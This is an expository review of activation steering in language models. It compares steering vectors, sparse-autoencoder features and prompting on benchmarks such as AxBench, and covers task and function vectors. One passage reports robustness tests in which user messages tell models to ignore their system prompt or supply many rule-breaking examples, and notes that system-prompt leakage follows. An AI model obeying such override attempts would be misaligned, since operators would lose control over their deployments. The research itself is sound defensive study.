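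Clamping a feature for errors in code to a high value made the model invent an error message for a program that had no bug. Clamping it far below zero made the model predict what a faulty program would have printed without the bug.

However, researchers can't count on finding a feature for a particular concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder. A feature that is active on a concept may also fail to make the model produce that concept. Arad and colleagues describe a feature at layer 8 that was active on the word "primary". Steering with it at a moderate strength had no visible effect, and at a high strength the model wrote "school" over and over.

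They therefore tested each feature by strengthening it while the model read "In my experience," and checking whether the words associated with the feature became more likely. Keeping only the features that passed a strict version of this test raised the AxBench score at layer 20 from 0.293 to 0.546, though some of the rise comes from leaving the difficult features out of the average.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that this test made only a modest difference. They matched features to the tags that users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the chosen features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. The low early scores for sparse autoencoders seem to come largely from poorly chosen or poorly labelled features. Even so, they call feature steering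 "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

### Copying a state from one run to another

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of adding to it, usually to find out what that activation does. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". A researcher saves the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" at layer 10, then runs the Eiffel Tower sentence and overwrites the matching activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied activation carried information that determines the answer. Repeating this at other layers and tokens shows which tokens carry that information at each layer. *Reading Between the Dots* used a similar method when it transplanted keys and values between questions.

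A researcher can also copy only part of an activation. If the first entry holds the city, patching (3, 0) into (1, 2) gives (3, 2). Since real models rarely keep a concept in one entry, Lee and colleagues describe a method that learns a rotation of the space, swaps a few of the rotated entries and then rotates back. Patching leaves no strength to choose, because the copied values come from a real run. The mixture of two runs may still be a state that the model would never reach by itself. (What a successful patch proves about the mechanism is a harder question.)

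Weight editing changes the model itself, for example by altering a few weights so that it always places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Like fine-tuning, the edit lasts until someone reverses it. Turner and colleagues note that weight editing can harm a model's general performance. Steering and weight editing overlap, because adding the same vector at every token has exactly the same effect as building an extra constant into the layer.

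### Strength, layer and position

The strengths in different papers are not comparable, because the change to the model's internal state is the strength multiplied by the vector, and vectors differ in length. Kialy and colleagues went as far as −150 on Gemma. Subbiah and colleagues searched between 1 and 5 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they scaled all their vectors to length one, they used a strength of 58 for Qwen at layer 20 but only 8 for Llama.

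Researchers find the layer and strength by trial. For each trait, Subbiah and colleagues tried layers 16 and 20 with whole-number strengths, then refined the strength in steps of 0.1. They kept the setting with the highest trait score among those whose texts averaged at least 75 out of 100 for coherence.

Steering usually works best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including refusal and flattery, in which layer 15 of 28 was best. A plausible reason is that abstract properties of the text aren't yet represented in the early layers, while few layers remain to process a change made near the end. But the best layer depends on the concept. For the wedding vector it was layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48, perhaps because a topic is easier to recognise than an attitude. The mathematical arguments for linear representations apply only to the last layer, and nobody has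 explained why the clearest linear representations in experiments are in earlier layers.

The position in the text matters both when recording activations and when adding the vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of setting up the contrasting texts. Some recorded the activation at the answer letter and others just before the model answered. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1. For vectors from different setups, it ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86, yet all seven setups steered about equally well on average. More than one direction can therefore steer a model toward the same behaviour.

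### Why too strong a push produces nonsense

Arad and colleagues steered a Gemma 2 model with a feature for hair. At a low strength, this had no effect. At the best strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it repeated the word "hair" until it reached its token limit.

The model repeats "hair" partly because a vector added to the residual stream stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it, so it adds to the word's score at every position. Once that addition outweighs everything the context contributes, "hair" gets the highest score every time. The repeated words then become input, and after ten copies of a word, a model tends to give a high probability to another.

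A strong push also makes other information hard for later layers to detect, because transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. In the two-dimensional example, the push doesn't change the second entry of h = (1, 2), which initially makes up 89% of the vector's length. But that share falls to 45% after a push of strength 1.5, and to 6% after one of strength 15, which gives (31, 2).

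The later layers also learned to work with the kinds of activation that occur in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models these activations as a surface in activation space and assumes that later layers become less reliable the further a push moves the activation from this surface. If the surface is curved, a straight push leaves it quickly. On questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving the activation along the curve shifted the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, whereas moving it in a straight line produced unnatural mixtures of answers.

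Strong steering can make text much worse even when the activation's length is kept fixed, according to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). Letting the length grow a little lowered perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model, by a factor of up to 1.8.

The range of usable steering strengths is often narrow, as *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) notes. In Qwen2.5-7B, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that amplifying a trait made text incoherent at lower strengths than suppressing it did. Standard tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict this loss of coherence, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a steered model still writes sensibly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, also became incoherent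 when steered uniformly at high strengths.

As steering gets stronger, the target behaviour may weaken before the text becomes unreadable. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that most traits increased up to a moderate steering strength and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. But in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which steered a model towards seven types of question, the match with the target type kept rising even as fluency dropped.

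### How often steering works

Steering can work on average and still backfire on many inputs. Braun and colleagues tested difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 500 test questions per behaviour. For each question, they measured the difference between the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and its score for the other answer, with and without steering. Steering moved this difference in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce roughly 50%. These shifts don't always change the model's answer, since the measure counts even tiny ones.

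This can happen because the vector is an average. If the activations for one pair of texts differ by (5, 0) and those for another differ by (−1, 0), the average difference is (2, 0), which pushes inputs like the second pair the wrong way. Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector.

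Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. The two results are compatible because the distance between two averages doesn't measure how widely the examples scatter around them, and steering success seems to depend on the scatter rather than on the distance. This would also explain why vectors built from more examples still worked at higher steering strengths in Bas and Novak's tests, even though the raw differences shrank.

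Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, always at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100. Personality traits such as extraversion averaged 90.8, misaligned behaviours such as deception 71.3, stock characters such as pirates 67.1, and public figures such as Marie Curie only 51.4. The model can imitate Curie well when prompted to, so it doesn't lack the knowledge. They conclude that steering can shift a general disposition but can't make the model recall a body of facts. The steering that produced the high scores also made the replies worse, with coherence averaging only 49.3 and relevance to the question 44.0. Using a different layer for each behaviour might have improved both.

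Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 writing styles. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone were among the ten most steerable in both Qwen and Llama, while rhyme, screenplays and question-and-answer format were among the ten least. A constant vector pushes equally at every token, which suits a tone that runs through the whole text. Rhyme is harder because it matters mainly at the ends of lines, and a constant vector can't push differently there.

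Many vectors also lost much of their effect on new tasks. The researchers had built and tuned them on short general questions, then used them for writing summaries and emails. The vectors for second-person writing and for headers transferred poorly in both models, while the vector for tweet style had a stronger effect. The loss was greater for summaries than for emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because a different judge rated the new tasks on a different scale. But *SteerCheck* (2026) cites other studies that also found vectors fragile, with results that changed when the prompt or the activations used to build the vector changed.

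Combining vectors made the results worse. The table shows how scores changed when Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at once on the original kind of question. Changes are in points on a 100-point scale, relative to steering for one trait at a time.

| How the vectors were combined | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
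| Added, after removing their overlap | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Averaged at their tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Averaged at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Averaged at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Only the equal-length methods kept the text coherent in both models, and one of the two traits often dominated. Most methods left little or no sign of the requested styles when the researchers used four vectors on the summary and email tasks. For the equal-length methods, part of the reason is that the total strength stayed fixed as the researchers added vectors, so each of four vectors had half the strength that each of two had. Raising the total might restore the styles, but the researchers would have to tune it again for every number of traits, and the added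 strength could make the text less coherent.

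## Which controls behaviour better, prompts or internal interventions?

Making a good steering vector requires examples, a choice of layer and a search for the right strength, while a prompt needs only a sentence or two. The extra work is worthwhile only if the vector does something better than a prompt can. In most published tests, prompts bring a chosen subject into a model's replies more reliably than vectors do, and they harm the rest of the reply less. Vectors have done better on some small models, at making text less toxic, and when the input also contains an instruction to do the opposite.

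### A common test

Researchers used to test each steering method on tasks of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts, fine-tuning and internal interventions on the same task. The model must respond to an ordinary request, such as to write a poem, and include an unrelated concept, such as apple trees. The benchmark has four sets of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in each of the instruction-tuned models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

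For the prompt condition, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept. Methods that need training get 72 example replies that contain the concept and 72 that don't. A judge model then rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on the concept, the request and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. For four possible replies to "write a poem", the ratings might be:

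| Reply | Concept | Request | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good poem about an apple tree | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| A good poem with one forced mention of apples | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| A good poem with no apples in it | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| "apple apple apple apple" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

With an ordinary mean, an unsteered model would score 1.33 for writing good poems that ignore the concept, but the harmonic mean prevents this.

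At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting scored 1.075, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1 and much less for difference in means and the sparse autoencoder. LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning that learns changes to the activations of the prompt's tokens, came closest to prompting, at 0.777. The average of 1.075 doesn't show how good a typical reply was, because a method could score about that much if slightly more than half of its replies were perfect and the rest failed completely, or if nearly all of them were mediocre in every respect.

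*AxBench* also tested how well methods detect whether a text contains a concept. Difference in means did much better on this task and was among the best methods. So a direction can be very good for detecting a concept and still be poor for making a model write about it.

### Vectors trained on replies

Difference in means never checks what the vector does to the model's writing. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added, training makes the reply with the concept more probable relative to the plain one. Training also covers the opposite case. It removes whatever part of the activation points along the vector, and makes the plain reply more probable:

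h' = h − (max(0, h·v) / |v|²) v

If h is (3, 1) and v is (2, 0), then h·v is 6 and |v|² is 4, so h' is (3, 1) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1). This method, RePS, raised the score of a single vector at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model to 0.892.

RePS adds its steering vector at every token, including each one the model writes. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced PrOSV (prompt-only steering vector), which adds the vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Attention can still carry information from these four positions to every later token. They also trained the vector's strength together with its direction, so nobody has to search for the right strength afterwards.

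Adding the vector to fewer tokens can work better, as a trial with ten concepts on Qwen2.5-32B shows. Adding it to the whole prompt gave the highest concept rating, 1.58 out of 2, but an overall score of only 0.88. Adding it to four tokens lowered the concept rating to 1.33 but raised the overall score to 1.16.

The main methods scored as follows on the full benchmark. A dash means the studies discussed here give no score. LoReFT's score on Gemma 3 27B comes from the usual training on example replies, and RePS training raised it to 0.436.

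| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 | 1.547 |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 | – |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 | 1.269 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | – | 0.129 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 | – | – |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.191 | – | – |

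PrOSV narrowly beat prompting on the 32-billion-weight model, in a test that covered 100 concepts instead of 500. When Bao and colleagues trained the same kind of vector to imitate example replies instead of preferring one reply to another, it scored 1.049, just below the prompt. They note that prompting did no better on the 32-billion model than on the 9-billion one, and conclude that vectors benefit more from larger models. But on Gemma 3, the prompt's lead over a RePS vector was 0.256 at 12 billion weights and 0.278 at 27 billion, compared with 0.183 on the 9-billion Gemma 2. Replies in the Gemma 3 tests could be six times as long, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, prompting was clearly ahead on a model nearly as large as the Qwen one, so PrOSV's win may have more to do with Qwen, or with the prompts written for it, than with size.

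Sparse autoencoders have also improved, mostly because researchers got better at choosing features, but they still do not match prompting. The filter that Arad and colleagues used reached 0.546 at layer 20. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, and scored higher than that filter on three models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it, partly because an autoencoder may split a concept among several similar features.

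### Adding a concept and removing one

AxBench scores mainly reward adding a concept to a reply. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested adding and removing concepts separately in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They used SmolLM3-3B and three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They compared prompting and fine-tuning with three ways of changing activations: difference in means, inference-time intervention, and a method that learns to make activations on ordinary texts more like those on texts about the concept.

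In the addition task, the models answered 100 open-ended requests, such as to tell a story, and had to bring in one of 60 concepts, such as carrots. The steering prompts briefly told the model that it was, for example, a chatbot specialising in carrots. Prompting and fine-tuning produced more relevant and more fluent text than any of the three activation methods. When those methods brought in the concept, the text was often incoherent. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

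On the instruction-tuned models, the activation methods hardly worked. Concept ratings were barely above those of unsteered models, and the replies remained fluent and followed the request but did not mention carrots. Every model in the AxBench results above is also instruction-tuned, and the better vectors clearly changed what those models wrote, so Macocco and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering is too broad. RePS trains a vector by its effect on the model's replies, whereas the three methods here are fitted only to activations, which may explain much of the difference.

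To test removal, the researchers gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic text. All three activation methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a wide margin. But Wu, Yu and colleagues found that prompting worked better for removing ordinary AxBench concepts. A prompt telling the 9-billion-parameter model to avoid the concept scored 1.447, while a RePS vector with its sign reversed scored 1.100. On Gemma 3 27B, the prompt scored 1.258 and the vector 1.031.

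The two studies score removal differently. Wu, Yu and colleagues scored replies on whether they avoided the concept, were fluent and followed the request, so a garbled reply scored badly. Macocco and colleagues' rating measured only toxicity, and garbled text often isn't toxic. Toxicity was also the only property they tried to remove, and it may be a special case. They say that better-written prompts might have worked better. The results support trying a vector to reduce toxicity, but not the general claim that vectors are better than prompts at removing a concept or property.

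### Summaries with prompts, vectors and both

Summarising is a harder test of steering than writing a poem, because the summary also has to stay true to its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. For each property they steered, they built difference-in-means vectors from 100 pairs of texts and compared them with prompts that encouraged or discouraged that property.

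The table shows average results for the smallest Llama model on news articles. For reading difficulty, the encouraging prompt asked for simple language.

| Property | Vector at −2 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Vector at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a chosen topic | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
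| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.69 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.40 |

Vectors had much more effect than prompts on topic and sentiment, but prompts did better on reading difficulty. On larger models, the two methods were about equally strong. Prompts had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, while vectors damaged it as their strength increased. The models first made up facts that suited the steering, such as cheerful events that weren't in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models could be steered more strongly before either problem appeared.

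Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave the most control. Moving the average sentiment of Gemma 3 12B's summaries by about 0.5 in either direction took a strength of about 1.5 with the vector alone, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt added. The combination also made Llama 3B write toxic summaries that were still readable, which neither method did alone. At strengths above 1, however, adding the prompt could damage the summary more than using the vector alone, so the combination is useful mainly because it allows a lower vector strength.

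The researchers also tried switching the vector off at any token where the activation already pointed further towards the target than the average training example did. This preserved the quality of the text but weakened the control, as lowering the vector's strength would.

### How fair are these comparisons?

The choice of concepts affects the scores. AxBench took its concepts from labels that a language model had written for sparse-autoencoder features, and some of these labels describe their feature badly. When Jørgensen and Hansen used simple Stack Exchange tags instead, autoencoder scores rose, but so did prompting scores, presumably because the model interpreted the simpler labels more accurately. The gap in concept ratings almost closed, though prompting stayed ahead overall. The task may also favour prompts, since asking for a mention of apple trees can be easier than describing a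 personality or a tone of voice.

The judge is another source of error. Macocco and colleagues rated about 1,200 texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and compared their ratings with those of their judge, OLMo2-32B:

| Rating | Same rating from person and judge | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the concept | 84% | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 85% | 0.62 |
| Follows the request | 69% | 0.46 |

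Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the disagreement about following requests came from replies that the judge rated more generously. For example, one model was told to explain a belief but instead explained what the word "belief" means. This judge is accurate enough to detect large differences in concept ratings, but the check doesn't cover GPT-4o-mini, which rated the AxBench replies. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that plainly matched their concept but that the AxBench judge gave a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, they found that Danish students tended to give somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini, but they found no clear bias towards any method.

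Measures of fluency that take less computation than a judge can be less reliable. Across Macocco and colleagues' experiments, perplexity had no correlation with fluency, because the sentence about being a carrot is very predictable once a model has repeated it a few times. The share of different words in a text, which takes one line of code to compute, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. Studies that rely on perplexity to show that steering leaves text intact may therefore have missed this kind of repetition.

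Repeating a test can change the result. Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench sparse-autoencoder test without their filter and got 0.293 instead of the original 0.191 at layer 20, and 0.387 instead of 0.140 at layer 31. They suggest that a different sample of requests or an unstable judge caused the changes. Because scores can shift this much, a difference of 0.04, like the one between PrOSV and prompting on Qwen, is weak evidence until someone repeats the test. Prompting's lead of 0.75 over difference in means is much more reliable.

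A vector's score also depends heavily on the strength used. AxBench uses ten requests per concept, five to choose the strength and five to score the vector, so an unlucky choice can easily lower the score. Strength matters during training too. On the 9-billion-parameter model, vectors trained at a fixed strength of 1 scored 0.024, while similar vectors trained at a range of strengths scored 0.788. A low score for a steering method may therefore only reflect poor training.

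Prompts also varied a lot in quality. AxBench had a language model write a detailed instruction for each concept, sometimes with examples, while Macocco and colleagues used one-line templates. Neither study searched for the best wording the way researchers searched for the best strength or layer. A better prompt might widen prompting's lead on AxBench or remove the vectors' advantage on toxicity.

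All these models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Prompting improves as models get better at following instructions, and the summarisation study found that prompting gained more from model size than steering did. This makes it more likely that prompting would control behaviour better than steering on a flagship model.

### Reasons to use a vector anyway

Prompts have a clear practical advantage because a vector requires access to the model's activations, and someone has to make a new one for each model. So the argument for vectors depends on their benefits to people who run a model themselves.

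Steering with a vector may take less computation per request than prompting. Adding a vector takes a few thousand additions per token, while processing one extra prompt token in a model with nine billion weights takes about 18 billion operations. But an operator can store the keys and values for a fixed prompt and reuse them, so most of that computation happens only once. Bao and colleagues report that steering a few prompt tokens adds 37 times less computation than steering every token, but this figure doesn't compare steering with prompting. Vectors also take more work to set up. Choosing a strength usually means generating hundreds of replies for each vector, which takes enough computation to handle a great many requests with a longer prompt.

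The harm to a model's other abilities can easily outweigh any saving. Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B towards unrelated concepts while it answered questions from short versions of MMLU and GSM8K:

| Method | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | Steering score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.0% | 97.0% | – |
| Prompt | 63.8% | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| PrOSV | 59.2% | 79.2% | 1.08 |
| Vector at every token | 39.2% | 6.9% | 0.90 |

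Making a model mention an irrelevant concept lowers its accuracy with any method, but adding a vector at every token left the model almost unable to solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The GSM8K prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and prompting also had a large lead in steering score on them, although PrOSV had narrowly beaten it on the short requests in AxBench.

A vector also gives graded control, because its strength is a number. In the summarisation study, the average sentiment of Llama 8B's summaries rose steadily from negative to positive as the strength increased, but their quality dropped outside strengths of about −1.5 to 1.5. The study tested only three wordings of each prompt, so it can't show whether asking for a "slightly" or "very" positive summary would give equally fine control.

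The best-supported advantage of vectors is that conflicting text in the input weakens them less. Wu, Yu and colleagues chose 20 behaviours that a program can check for, such as including a telephone number, and tried to stop the model from showing them, either with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or with a vector. The user's message then told the model to ignore the system prompt. Higher scores mean that the model still avoided the behaviour and also wrote a good reply:

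| Model | System prompt before the request | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The system prompt became less effective as the models got larger, probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the user's instruction to ignore earlier ones. The vector doesn't depend on the model obeying any text. However, the Gemma 2 scores above are for the better of two layers, and at the other layer the vector did worse than the system prompt on both models.

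The result was less one-sided for another kind of attack, in which the researchers filled Gemma 3 12B's input with many example exchanges that broke the rule. The vector worked much better than a system prompt placed before the request, but only about as well as one placed after it. Putting the system prompt last made the model more likely to reveal the prompt to the user. A vector avoids this problem because it contains no text.

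Bao and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the operator wants a concept included and the user asks to leave it out. Prompting was again the easiest method to override, and vectors applied at every token were the hardest. Those vectors also lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores the most, and reducing their strength did not remove the trade-off. PrOSV offered a better compromise between resistance to the user's request and benchmark performance. An operator enforcing a safety rule would want this resistance, but it may also prevent a user with a good reason from turning the behaviour off by asking.

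## What does a prompt change inside the model?

In most tests, prompts control a model's behaviour better than steering vectors do, although both work by changing activations. Researchers test which of a prompt's changes matter by copying activations from a run with the prompt into a run without it and checking whether the same behaviour appears. The results depend on whether the prompt contains worked examples, instructions or a request to think step by step.

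### Worked examples

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will usually answer "Yellow", although the prompt contains no instruction to name colours. The model might compare corn with each example in turn, or it might first work out the rule and then apply it to corn.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single activation can hold the rule:

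1. They gave a model the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum →".
2. They saved the activation at the last arrow, partway through the layers, and called it a task vector.
3. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's activation at that layer with the task vector.

The later layers then had the word "corn" and the task vector, but no examples. The task vector couldn't contain the answer for corn, because corn wasn't in the prompt that produced it.

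The experiments covered 18 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. With a task vector instead of examples, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither, they kept only 10–20%.

A task vector can override the examples in a prompt. In one test, the prompt showed verbs changing to the past tense, while the inserted vector came from examples of the "-ing" form. The model wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two similar tests, it did the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. All these tasks have one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues note that harder tasks may need more than one vector.

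Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with good examples. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that no rule connected them to the questions, and put back one head's average output at a time:

effect of a head = p(right answer, shuffled examples, head's good output put back) − p(right answer, shuffled examples)

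GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, has 448 attention heads. The researchers kept the ten with the largest average effect, which mostly attended to the answers in the examples. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Adding it about a third of the way through the layers raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples in the prompt. For Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model got right with ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces.

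The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but adding the function vector for opposites made it do so 68% of the time. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to start a computation that the following layers carry out, and probably doesn't just raise the scores of likely answers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector acts like one representative example. If so, it should work best on tasks that a single good example can convey.

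### The same task in a different format

The function vector for opposites may not be the model's concept of "opposite". In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They used seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, and wrote examples of each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

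Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, whereas a vector for the concept should be similar in every format. The researchers then searched for attention heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format, and summed those outputs to make what they call concept vectors. In each model, at most four of the 20 heads that ranked highest on this similarity measure were also among the 20 with the largest causal effects.

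To compare the vectors, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed two tasks, such as giving opposites and translating into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave the opposite, "sweet", a probability of 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most when they added a vector for opposites. Changes are in percentage points.

| Examples used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
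|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in *sucré*, French for sweet (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice examples made the model start a multiple-choice answer, because the correct options in those examples looked like "(d)". The vector had encoded something like "choose the opposite from a list", including the answer format.

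The concept vectors were more consistent than the function vectors but weaker. They hardly worked on prompts with no examples, so they seem to strengthen a task the prompt has already introduced, whereas function vectors can start one. It isn't clear what the concept heads normally do. They might detect the relation for other heads to act on, or be a backup. Changing one head at a time could miss the importance of a backup, since the main heads would still be working.

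So a model can represent a relation in a general form and still rely mostly on something more specific to do the task.

### Instructions and examples use different attention heads

A short instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" can replace the examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from such instructions. In the best models, adding these vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

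The researchers then compared the 20 most influential heads for instructions with the 20 most influential for examples. The two sets shared only four heads in the Llama 3.1 models with eight billion weights, and seven in the Llama 3.2 models with three billion. Instructions and examples therefore lead to the same answers through partly different heads, which may be why prompts that combine them often work well. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, but sometimes adding one of them twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from stronger steering.

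Instruction vectors were more effective in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but vectors taken from an instruction-tuned model could also steer its base version. This suggests that the base model could do more of these tasks than its responses to instructions showed, and that instruction tuning may have made the model better at turning an instruction into a usable vector.

### How an instruction acts on a long reply

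An instruction to flatter the user has to influence a whole reply, not just one word. Heyman and Vandeputte, in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this influence token by token. They had a model write a reply with the instruction in its prompt. Then they ran the model over that same reply twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and subtracted:

prompt's intervention = activation with the instruction − activation without it

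The reply has to be the same in both runs, because different words would change the activations even if the instruction had no effect. Suppose the activation at one token is (4, 2) with the instruction and (1, 2) without it, and at the next token it is (1, 1) in both runs. The prompt's intervention is the difference between the runs, which is (3, 0) at the first token and (0, 0) at the second. A constant steering vector of (1.5, 0) would add half the prompt's change at the first token, and would add the same amount at the second, where the prompt changes nothing.

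Real prompts change some activations much more than others. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic hardly changed some activations, and had its strongest effects at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering. This pattern would be expected if the instruction mainly affects choices between plausible next tokens. After "I", the model could write "agree" or "doubt", but after "wholeheart", the next token will almost certainly be "edly", whatever the instruction.

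A steering method could imitate this by setting a different strength for each token. The researchers' method, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), uses a small probe to do so:

strength = max(0, w·h + b)

h' = h + α × strength × v

Here h is the activation before steering, v is the steering vector and α is the overall strength. Training finds v and the probe's settings, w and b. If w is (0, 1) and b is −1, an activation of (1, 2) gets a strength of 1, while (1, 0.5) gets 0 and stays as it is. An activation can plausibly determine how strongly it is steered, because in attention the query that determines the instruction's weight is also computed from the current token's activation.

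In the version of PSR that best imitates prompting, training adjusts v, w and b at every layer to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces. For persona traits, training uses only replies that a judge model rated as coherent and as showing the trait. Because this excludes the prompt's failures, PSR could in principle do better than the prompt.

### How well the imitation works

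Heyman and Vandeputte scored the imitation by dividing the size of its error by the size of the prompt's intervention. A score of 0 means a perfect copy, and a score of 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. In Llama-3.2-3B, they compared PSR with a second prompt that also asked for sycophancy. From about layer 10 onwards, PSR was closer to the original prompt's effect than the second prompt was.

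This comparison gives PSR an advantage. The training data for each trait came from five differently worded instructions, so PSR presumably learned something like their average effect. An average tends to be closer to each of the effects it combines than those effects are to one another.

Vectors added at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, which means they were further from the prompt's effect than no steering. They scored below 1 in later layers, apparently because those layers turned a constant change into something more like the uneven change that a prompt produces. This may explain why constant vectors can steer a model at all.

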